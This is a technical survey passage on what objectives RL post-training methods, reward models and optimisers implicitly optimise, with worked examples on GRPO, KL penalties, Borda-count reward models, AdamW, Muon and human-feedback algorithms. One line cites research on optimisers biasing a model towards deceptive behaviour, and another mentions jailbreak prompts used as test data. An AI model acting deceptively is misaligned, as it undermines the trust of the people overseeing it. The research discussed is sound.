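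Their argument concerns where training ends if it reaches the global maximum. Actual training runs stop well before the model answers everything correctly, and until then h determines which questions the model improves on first. How often the code selects each question also affects this order because, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* points out, the selection probability multiplies κ. For instance, a curriculum that picks each question with probability √(p(1 − p)) would cancel GRPO's division and restore the objective p.

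### Whether the choice of h matters in practice

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* disagrees with Davis and Recht on both theory and evidence. It argues for log p because supervised learning maximises the log probability of the correct answer, and reinforcement learning on p is only a first-order approximation to this. Davis and Recht anticipate this argument, saying that log p is a likelihood in the usual sense only if each question has a single correct answer. The likelihood reading seems right for a maths problem with one final number, where the steps leading to it are unobserved, but it is only an analogy when a proof or program has many acceptable versions.

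The paper makes a stronger claim about its experiments, reporting that its version of the log objective did at least as well as GRPO and a REINFORCE variant on every model and task tested. On mathematical reasoning, it was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra attempts into solved problems, given a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. The two-question example would lead one to expect an advantage with many attempts.

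Other results suggest that the difference between p and arcsin√p is small. "It Takes Two" found that GRPO with two samples per question matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey. The survey attributes this to a hidden contrast between the better and the worse answer. By the calculation above, two-sample GRPO can be described more simply as REINFORCE on p with a different source of noise. If it does as well as the 16-sample version, GRPO's success does not depend on the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions.

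*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reported results less favourable to small groups. It tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 samples on models with 7 billion parameters. The largest group gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct questions, while the best size for a fixed compute budget varied with the budget. The paper attributes this to noise, but changing the group size in GRPO also changes the objective, so neither experiment can separate the two effects. A cleaner test would fix the number of samples and change only the weights b_s and a_s.

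### Length and difficulty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe two biases in GRPO. The one they call difficulty bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. It is equivalent to the arcsine objective, which gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would get if the objective were p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the gradient still shrinks towards both extremes, but in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), if the contrast between right and wrong answers stays the same. The gradient for a question with a 2% success rate is then 28% as large as for one with a 50% success rate. Without the division, it would be 8% as large.

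The length bias arises because GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. As a result, wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token when they are long, and right answers get a larger boost per token when they are short.

A small case shows what this does to the objective. Take groups of two, let every right answer have 100 tokens, and let a share ℓ of the wrong answers have 400 tokens and the rest 100. One parameter sets p and another sets ℓ, each through the usual S-shaped curve. The expected updates per answer are

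to the parameter for p: p(1 − p)(1 − 0.75pℓ)/100

to the parameter for ℓ: 0.75 p(1 − p) ℓ(1 − ℓ)/100

The second is always positive, so the wrong answers keep getting longer even though the reward doesn't depend on their length. The pair also fails the symmetry test, because a larger ℓ always slows the growth of p, while a larger p speeds up the growth of ℓ when p is below one half. The update that results from dividing by length is therefore not the gradient of any function.

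Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of by length. By the formula for κ, this restores the objective p, multiplied by 1 − 1/M. They used each algorithm to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a standard set of maths problems. Under both, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO.

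The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took that as a sign of emerging reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the division by length. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, though PPO's published formula does not include it.

Other measurements are consistent with this bias but show a modest effect. On 100 primary-school maths problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers under GRPO grew from 281 tokens at an early checkpoint to 295 later, while right answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method gave longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone. At least some findings made with GRPO still hold after the bias is removed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought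 Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to repeat its comparison of training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, and saw the same trends.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Many training runs also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the trained model π. With reward r and a coefficient β, the stated objective is

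J = E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite this. Define a target distribution π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting for r gives

J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Since Z does not depend on the parameters, raising J is the same as bringing the model closer to π*. π* has the form of a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for everything an AI agent does during a task.

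Suppose a model gives three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first reply, even though the second is nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. With a penalty of weight β = 1, the optimum is (0.59, 0.32, 0.09), and with β = 0.1 it is (0.82, 0.18, 0.00). They conclude that the method works more because it brings the model close to a target distribution than because it maximises reward. As support, they cite a method that minimises a similar divergence and gets comparable results without using reinforcement learning.

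However, a model may never get near π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why expected reward in real runs grows roughly as the square root of the divergence.

The penalty also limits Davis and Recht's argument about expressive models. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 0.1 on one question and β is 0.5. The penalised optimum is a success rate of 0.45 if h is p, 0.68 if h is log p, and 1 with GRPO's weights in a very large group. Even a model that can represent any policy then reaches different success rates under different h, because h determines how much reward there is to offset the penalty.

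The gradient that the software computes also depends on where the penalty appears in the code. If the programmer subtracts the penalty, β log(π/π₀), from the reward, the software treats it as a constant and omits one term of the gradient. That term is a multiple of the average of ∇log π, which is zero, so the code still performs gradient ascent on J.

GRPO instead adds a separate penalty to the loss for each sampled answer:

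D = π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

The average of D over answers from the current model equals KL(π‖π₀), as intended. But the code differentiates D while holding the samples fixed. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the result is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether the designers meant this.

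Unlike the intended penalty, KL(π₀‖π) grows very large if the model almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the reference model is right 10% of the time, groups contain two answers, and β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used library. By their formula, training settles at a success rate of 0.964. With the intended penalty, the wrong answer would have a probability of about one in eight billion. GRPO's penalty is weaker in larger groups, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the model settles on one answer, and the reward term then grows relative to the penalty. In the limit of large groups, the success rate on the same question settles at 0.999.

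Their analysis leaves out clipping and describes only where training can converge. The question may also not matter for reasoning tasks, since Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. The penalty is usually there because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, and a rule that checks the final answer does not have that weakness.

### What a learned reward model measures

For most requests, no rule can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators instead compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It assigns each response a score u and predicts that annotators will prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))). Training minimises the log loss of these predictions.

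Annotators disagree, and the reward model is trained without information about who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model's scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average share of wins against the others.

This follows from the gradient. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to u(a) is zero, so the sum of a's predicted win rates over all its opponents equals the sum of its actual win rates. The predicted sum rises with u(a), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can assign any scores. Slightly regularising the scores towards zero ensures that a minimum exists and does not change their order.

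Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can tell them about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 80% of the annotators come from richer families and value essay tips at 1, a campus guide at 0.5 and information about the grant at 0. The other 20% agree about the first two but value the grant information at 10. The grant information has the highest average value, 2, but it is preferred in only 20% of its comparisons. Essay tips are preferred in 90% and the campus guide in 40%, so the reward model ranks the grant information last.

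The ranking can also depend on which other responses are in the data. If 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 72.5%, so B gets the higher score. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A gets the higher score. A company may therefore change its implicit objective by changing how it selects responses for comparison, even if the loss stays the same.

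A better loss function cannot reliably recover the average value from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that uses only the outcomes of comparisons will get the order of average values wrong for some population. They also prove that if the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every response, the Borda order and the order of average values are the same.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They then scored pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response for 52% of the prompts, one trained on the harmlessness data for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. Their alternative learns a range of scores for each response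 and uses the low end of that range to rate the response. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

The theorem determines the order of the scores but not their spacing. An optimiser that finds the single best response needs only the order, but under a KL penalty the target distribution depends on e^(r/β), so the spacing also matters.

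### Self-play fine-tuning

Some methods, such as self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), need neither a checker nor annotators. SPIN starts from a set of prompts with expert-written responses. In each round, the model writes its own response to each prompt, and the update makes the expert's response more probable relative to the model's.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an objective that does not support the comparison. It describes the training as a game in which one player chooses a reward that separates the expert's responses from the model's, and the other adjusts the model to earn more of that reward. In the simplest version, the reward must lie between −R and R. The first player's best choice is R for every response the expert gives more often than the model, and −R for the rest. The difference between the expert's average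 reward and the model's is then R times the sum of |π_expert − π| over all responses, which is zero only when the model copies the expert's distribution exactly.

Different versions of the algorithm minimise different distances to the expert. Li and colleagues find that a linear version of SPIN minimises the distance just described, known as total variation, and that the usual version minimises a KL divergence. Neither version bounds the implied reward, and they regard this as a cause of unstable training. They propose a version with a bounded reward and report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods. Their theory assumes that the model can represent the expert's distribution.

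Imitation can be a poor objective because, as Li and colleagues note, the expert's response may be no better than the model's. Suppose one response to a prompt is better than another, and the experts give the better one 70% of the time. A model that already gives it 90% of the time will learn to give it less often.

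## How step size, noise and the optimiser change the objective

The expected update describes a single step from given parameters. Training takes thousands of steps of finite size, usually on noisy batches of data, and an optimiser may rescale every gradient before applying it. All of this affects which parameters the learner reaches. Even if the expected update is exactly the downhill gradient of the stated loss, the learner can tend towards some solutions over others with the same loss, a tendency called implicit bias.

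### Finite steps

As the step size shrinks towards zero, gradient descent approaches a smooth path called gradient flow, along which dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). A step of finite size η is straight, so it leaves this path where the path curves. Backward error analysis, a method from the numerical study of differential equations, finds a different flow that stays closer to the steps. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applies this method to gradient descent.

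Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of L. Along gradient flow the velocity is −∇L and the acceleration is H∇L, so after a time η the parameters have reached

θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + …

A step of gradient descent ends at θ − η∇L, without the last term. To remove that term from the flow, add a small correction ηc to the velocity. Over a time η the correction moves the parameters by η²c, so it has to be c = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, which makes c equal to −¼ of that gradient. The corrected flow therefore runs downhill on a modified loss:

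L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖²

At the end of each step, the error is of order η² for the original flow and of order η³ for the corrected flow.

The loss θ²/2 provides a simple test of the modified loss. With η = 0.1, each gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9, which is the same as continuous decay at a rate of −ln(0.9)/0.1 ≈ 1.0536. Gradient flow on the original loss gives a rate of 1, while gradient flow on the modified loss, (1 + η/2) θ²/2, gives 1.05.

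In the same example, the method fails as the step size grows. At η = 0.5 the exact rate is 1.39 and the prediction is 1.25. Above η = 1 the parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, and above η = 2 it diverges, while the modified loss still predicts a smooth and ever faster descent. For a general loss, the method is accurate only when the step size times the curvature is small.

With only one minimum, the correction changes the speed of learning but not the destination. The destination can change when there are many minima. One of Barrett and Dherin's examples has two parameters, a and b, whose product should match a target. If the target is 1, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2 and every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. The modified loss is

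½ (1 − ab)² [1 + (η/2)(a² + b²)]

As long as some error remains, this favours a small a² + b², which is also the curvature at the minimum. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². Starting from (2, 0), gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is 4.5. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 ends at (1.83, 0.55), where the curvature is 3.7. A step of 0.4 is too large for the formula to be accurate here, but the shift is in the direction it predicts.

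The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss keeps every minimum of the original, including bad local ones. The penalty biases the learner only by changing its path. In small image classifiers, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to flatter solutions with better test accuracy, and that explicitly adding the penalty to the loss also improved accuracy. They could not calculate the largest step size for which the first correction is enough.

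### Shuffled batches

Most training uses a different batch of data at each step. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to an epoch, a full pass through the data in which the learner uses each of m batches once in random order.

Each batch's gradient depends on parameters that the earlier batches have already moved. Averaged over all orders, every batch comes after every other batch half the time, but no batch ever comes after itself. Those missing self-interactions leave a penalty behind. The average result of an epoch follows the gradient flow of

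L + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k‖²

where L_k is the loss on batch k. The penalty is η/4 times the squared gradient of the full loss, as before, plus η/4 times the average squared difference between a batch's gradient and the full gradient. The learner therefore also favours parameters at which the batches agree.

Unlike the penalty for full-batch training, this penalty can move the minimum. Suppose there are two batches, with gradients 3θ − 3 and θ + 3. The average gradient is 2θ, so the loss has its minimum at 0. With η = 0.01, the modified loss has its minimum at 0.0074, and the average position after many epochs is 0.0076. With η = 0.1, the minimum is at 0.067 and the average position is 0.081. If a model can fit every example perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero at the best solutions, so the penalty does not move them.

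The part of the penalty that comes from disagreement is roughly proportional to η divided by the batch size. This fits the rule of thumb that doubling the batch size does not hurt test accuracy if the step size is also doubled. Smith and colleagues confirmed the rule on CIFAR-10 for batches that were not too large. They also trained a network with a very small step size, 2⁻⁹, and added the penalty to the loss. Test accuracy was best with a penalty coefficient of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best step size for training without the added penalty.

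Smith and colleagues' derivation requires mη, the number of batches in an epoch times the step size, to be small, which they call an extreme approximation. The approximation gets worse with more data, and a run that passes through its data only once is a single very long epoch. The modified loss also can't describe the oscillations that appear when the step size is almost large enough to make training diverge. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that some wide networks reach their best test accuracy at such step sizes.

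*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the same kind of analysis to the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, which rescale each parameter's gradient.

### Noise that never dies out

If the step size stays constant, the noise from random batches keeps the parameters moving even after they reach a minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe where they go. With one parameter, curvature a, and gradient noise of variance c for a single example, batches of size S produce a bell curve around the minimum with variance

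ηc / (2aS)

With a, c and S all equal to 1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives 0.05, and solving the discrete update exactly gives 0.053. The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region, the steps are small, and the loss is close to quadratic there. Mandt and colleagues say these assumptions often fail early in training.

The bell curve has a density proportional to e^(−L/T), where T = ηc/(2S) acts as a temperature. Among all distributions over parameters, this one minimises the average loss minus T times the entropy, a measure of spread. The learner therefore has an objective, but for the distribution of its parameters rather than for any single setting. This objective favours wide minima. Given two equally deep minima with curvatures of 1 and 100, a learner with one parameter and the same noise everywhere would spend about ten times as long in the wider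 one. This assumes that it can cross between them, and the crossing time typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

With more than one parameter, the noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is x² + xy + y² and only the x component of the gradient is noisy. Solving Mandt and colleagues' equation for the spread gives a density that depends on x² + 4xy + 7y² instead of the loss. The loss is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the new expression is 1 at the first point and 7 at the second, so the learner spends less time near the second.

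The learner also circulates around the ellipses on which x² + 4xy + 7y² is constant, because part of its average motion is proportional to (2x + 7y, −x − 2y). The expected update is still the exact gradient of the loss, so it passes the symmetry test. The rotation appears only when the noise changes the function that describes the long-run distribution.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) prove a general version in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. The long-run density has the form e^(−Φ/T) for some potential Φ, and Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the small image networks they measured, the noise was very uneven, occupying only about 0.3% to 2% of the available dimensions. They also trained a tiny network for 100,000 epochs and found slow, repeating components in its path, as circulation would produce,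 but no sharp peaks at particular frequencies.

The theorem assumes that a unique long-run distribution exists and that the circulating flow neither piles up nor thins out anywhere. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that people train deep networks for only a few epochs, which may be too few to reach that distribution. They also show a picture of the learner circling a saddle point instead of settling in a minimum. They produce this behaviour by adding a rotation directly to the average motion and keeping the noise even. By their theorem, no loss function could produce that combination, so the picture illustrates strong circulation but is not an example of gradient descent on a loss.

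Smith and colleagues doubt that temperature explains why noisy training generalises well. They compared ordinary training with a variant that takes n smaller steps on each batch before moving on. When the steps are small enough, both methods have the same temperature and should behave alike, but the penalty in the modified loss is n times weaker for the variant. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy was 93.5% for ordinary training and 88.8% for the variant with n = 16, even though the variant made 16 times as many updates. This supports the view that the benefit comes from finite steps in the network they tested, but it does not establish whether the parameters circulate.

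### Choosing among classifiers with zero loss

Suppose a classifier has two weights and a single training example, with features (2, 1) and a positive label. Its score for the example is 2w₁ + w₂, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), approaches zero only as the score goes to infinity. Scaling up any weights that give a positive score drives the loss toward zero. The direction in which the weights grow determines how the classifier labels new examples.

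Gradient descent starting from zero always moves along (2, 1), so its weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1. A learner that uses only the sign of each gradient component, which is roughly how Adam behaves without noise, moves along (1, 1). Both drive the training loss to zero. On a new example with features (1, −1.5), gradient descent gives a positive score and the sign-based learner gives a negative one.

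*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when gradient descent trains on many examples, the weights end up pointing in the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, where an example's margin is its score, counted as positive when the answer is right. As the weights grow, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins soon supply nearly all of it. The weights therefore end up as a combination of those examples alone.

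The loss has no term for the length of the weights. The proof requires a linear classifier, data that it can separate perfectly, full batches, a small enough step, and a loss with an exponential tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that the result fails for losses whose tails fall off too slowly.

The direction also converges very slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one is typically of order 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. Soudry and colleagues suggest this as a reason a classifier can keep improving long after it classifies all its training data correctly.

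Disagreements on new examples are also why the subject interests alignment researchers. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the open problem of determining which optimisers and architectures most strongly bias a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

### AdamW

AdamW is one of the most widely used optimisers for language models. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by a fraction ηλ, which practitioners call weight decay. Without noise the ratio is close to the sign of the gradient, so the update is approximately

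θ ← θ − η [sign(∇L) + λθ]

While the gradient keeps one sign, the parameter θ moves until the weight decay term λθ cancels that sign, at θ = 1/λ or −1/λ. If θ reaches the minimum of the loss first, it stays there. AdamW therefore minimises the loss subject to |θ| ≤ 1/λ for every parameter.

Weight decay in AdamW resembles the ridge penalty λθ²/2 but has a different effect. For the loss (θ − 3)²/2 with λ = 1, AdamW settles at 1, while the ridge penalty gives 1.5. For the loss (θ − 0.5)²/2, AdamW reaches 0.5 exactly, while the ridge penalty gives 0.25.

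In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum under this limit. For a convex loss, that point is the constrained minimum. The theorem covers full-batch training with step sizes that never increase but sum to infinity. It also requires β₂ ≥ β₁, which means that the running average of squared gradients (controlled by β₂) has at least as long a memory as the running average of gradients (controlled by β₁).

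Xie and Li tested the limit on a two-layer language model. It held when β₁ and β₂ were equal, and when β₁ was 0.9 and β₂ was 0.95. It failed at the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, because ηλ was then larger than 1 − β₂ and the parameters changed faster than the average of squared gradients could adjust.

If batch noise of size σ dominates the average of squares, the ratio is close to ∇L/σ instead of the sign of the gradient, and the learner settles where ∇L + λσθ = 0. If σ is roughly constant, this point minimises the loss plus a ridge penalty of λσθ²/2, whose coefficient is larger for parameters with noisier gradients. In the example with a target of 3, noise of size 10 would move the resting point from 1 to about 0.26. Xie and Li likewise expect that parameters will rarely reach the limit when gradients are very noisy. The batch size can therefore determine which of the two objectives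 the same code implicitly optimises.

### Lion and Muon

Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, also takes the sign of its update and uses weight decay. According to Xie and Li, related work on a family of algorithms including Lion derives the same kind of constrained problem by constructing a Lyapunov function.

Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. In its ideal form, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) places Muon in the same family as Lion and shows that, with weight decay, it implicitly limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

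Without weight decay, ideal Muon also finds a maximum-margin classifier, but it maximises the margin for a given largest singular value of the weight matrix, whereas gradient descent maximises it for a given overall length. If the training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and ideal Muon learns equal weights.

Practical implementations of Muon only approximate this. The usual code divides the gradient by its length plus ε = 10⁻⁷, a constant that prevents division by zero, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that on separable data a linear classifier trained this way ends up with the same direction as under gradient descent. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the divisor is close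 to ε and the division only rescales the gradient. For such small inputs, the polynomial also just multiplies by a constant. Xie and Li cite a similar finding for Adam, whose code contains the same kind of constant.

The limit may have little to do with ordinary training. Applying the polynomial five times multiplies an input near zero by about 485, so the optimiser behaves like gradient descent only once the gradient is well below 10⁻⁹. A language model's loss stays far above zero, and its batch gradients are much larger than 10⁻⁹.

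At ordinary gradient sizes, the approximation matters more than ε. In the example with 2 and 1, the five applications turn the singular values into about 0.69 and 1.11 instead of 1 and 1. The weights then grow in the ratio 0.62 to 1, so the smaller feature gets the larger weight. Neither gradient descent nor ideal Muon gives this ratio. Wu and colleagues prove that with ε set to zero, this error in the ratio persists however long training lasts.

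Wu and colleagues also show that the ideal behaviour returns if a simpler polynomial is applied more times per step as training goes on. On five synthetic datasets of 12 examples each, this version closely tracked ideal Muon over 300,000 updates, while a version with three applications per step favoured gradient descent's solution. These experiments used linear classifiers and full batches, and they leave random batches and neural networks to future work.

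## Why the same feedback leads different algorithms to different behaviour

Two algorithms can learn different behaviour from the same feedback, even when step sizes are small and data are plentiful. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action B gives 0 and leads to a second step that gives 5. An algorithm that uses only the immediate reward scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it picks A. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9 scores B at 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it picks B.

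Q-learning is the right algorithm if the numbers are rewards to be added up over time. If they are a teacher's grades that already account for where each action leads, the other algorithm is right. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which kind of feedback they are, so designers choose an interpretation when they choose an update rule, whether or not they thought about it.

### Reward, agreement and advantage

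Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compare four algorithms under three kinds of feedback that a human trainer might give:

- Reward is the payoff of the latest step alone.
- Agreement (their term is policy feedback) is 1 if the action matches the policy that the trainer wants to teach, and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage is how much better the action is than the learner's current behaviour. In symbols it is Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values assume that the learner continues with its current policy.

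In the example, suppose the trainer wants B and the learner currently chooses each action half the time. The opening state is then worth (1 + 4.5)/2 = 2.75, and the trainer's signals are:

| | A | B | The step after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

The advantages change as the learner improves, even though the task stays the same. Once the learner always chooses B, the advantage of B is 0 and that of A is −3.5.

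TAMER, an algorithm designed to learn from human trainers, predicts the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add feedback from later steps, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account. In the table, it picks A under reward and B under agreement or advantage. Q-learning picks B in all three rows because it adds the discounted feedback from the next step. Under agreement, it scores B at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and A at 0.

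### What trainers do

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares, and scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but slow detour, and some took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

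People gave the first step of that third episode an average of +9.8 if their dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. So whether they praised or scolded the same step in the same place depended on what the dog had done before, and neither reward nor agreement can vary in this way.

Advantage only partly fits these results. It correctly predicts praise for a dog that has improved and criticism for one that has got worse. For a dog that repeats its detour, it predicts a score of about 0, but those dogs received the lowest average score.

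MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for feedback of this kind. Its basic rule is

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback. This is REINFORCE with f in place of the return. If f is the advantage, its V(s) term drops out of the average update, like a constant subtracted from the return in REINFORCE, so the learner needs no value estimates of its own.

COACH and TAMER can respond to reward in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

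TAMER treated the single reward as a new measurement of how good it was to stay. If it predicted 10 for staying and 6 for moving, for example, a reward of 1 that moved the first prediction halfway would lower it to 5.5, below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more probable. COACH also learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the paper's authors.

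### What COACH optimises

COACH can also give earlier actions some credit for later feedback, reduced by a factor λ for each step back. Adding up the updates over an episode, the action at step t receives the weight

f_t + λ f_{t+1} + λ² f_{t+2} + …

Under reward feedback, this is the shortened policy gradient that Nota and Thomas analysed, with λ in place of the discount factor. At λ = 1 nothing is discounted, so the update is the gradient of the total reward.

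Shah and colleagues object that COACH therefore ignores the task's discount factor. In their example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. With discounting, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only if γ > 0.6. COACH with λ = 1 learns to go left for every γ.

The variant E-COACH sets λ to 1 and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. Under reward feedback, the weight on the action at step t is then γᵗ times the discounted return that followed it, so E-COACH has the same expected update as REINFORCE with the outer weight restored. Under advantage feedback, the advantages of later actions average to zero whatever the learner did before them, so only the action's own advantage remains in expectation. The expected update is again the gradient of the discounted return.

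Shah and colleagues reach these conclusions about whether each algorithm learns the intended behaviour:

| | Reward | Agreement | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | No | Yes, if it explores enough | Unclear |
| Q-learning | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| COACH | Not always | Not always | Should do |
| E-COACH | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When E-COACH converges, it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, which need not be the best policy. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs per algorithm, E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly under reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

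Q-learning has no convergence proof under advantage feedback because the feedback and the policy depend on each other. Shah and colleagues conjecture that carefully reducing the step size would let both converge.

Some of the other entries need qualification, because the proofs for agreement value the target policy at 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that the feedback never stops. Suppose the episode ends at a goal and the learner is one step away from it. Moving to the goal earns 1 in total. Stepping away earns 0 and stepping back earns 1, so with γ = 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. A learner that maximises this total never reaches the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had often seen such "positive reward cycles" when they treated human feedback as reward. Scoring agreement as 0 and disagreement as −1 would remove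 the cycle.

The entry for COACH under agreement looks too pessimistic, at least for episodes of fixed length. If the policy can match the trainer's target, matching it at every step gives the highest total with or without discounting.

By contrast, the entry for COACH under advantage feedback looks too favourable. The original convergence argument assumes that the learner's data weight each state by its discounted frequency of visits, which code without the factor γᵗ does not do. The update still improves the discounted return if each state has its own parameters, but if states share parameters, it can fail as badly as in Nota and Thomas's example.

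### Mistaking advantage for reward

Researchers who train a reward model on comparisons between clips of behaviour that last several steps usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead prefer the clip with fewer mistakes. It measures a mistake by the optimal advantage, which is the value of taking an action and then acting perfectly, minus the value of acting perfectly throughout. In the opening example, the optimal advantage is −3.5 for A and 0 for both B and the step that follows.

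If people choose in this way, the model's scores estimate the optimal advantage, although the developers call them rewards. This mistake does no harm if the estimates are perfect. The best action in every state then scores 0 and no action scores higher, so the highest possible total from any state is 0. Whatever the discount factor, a learner achieves that total only by taking a best action every time. A learner that maximises only the immediate score also takes a best action every time.

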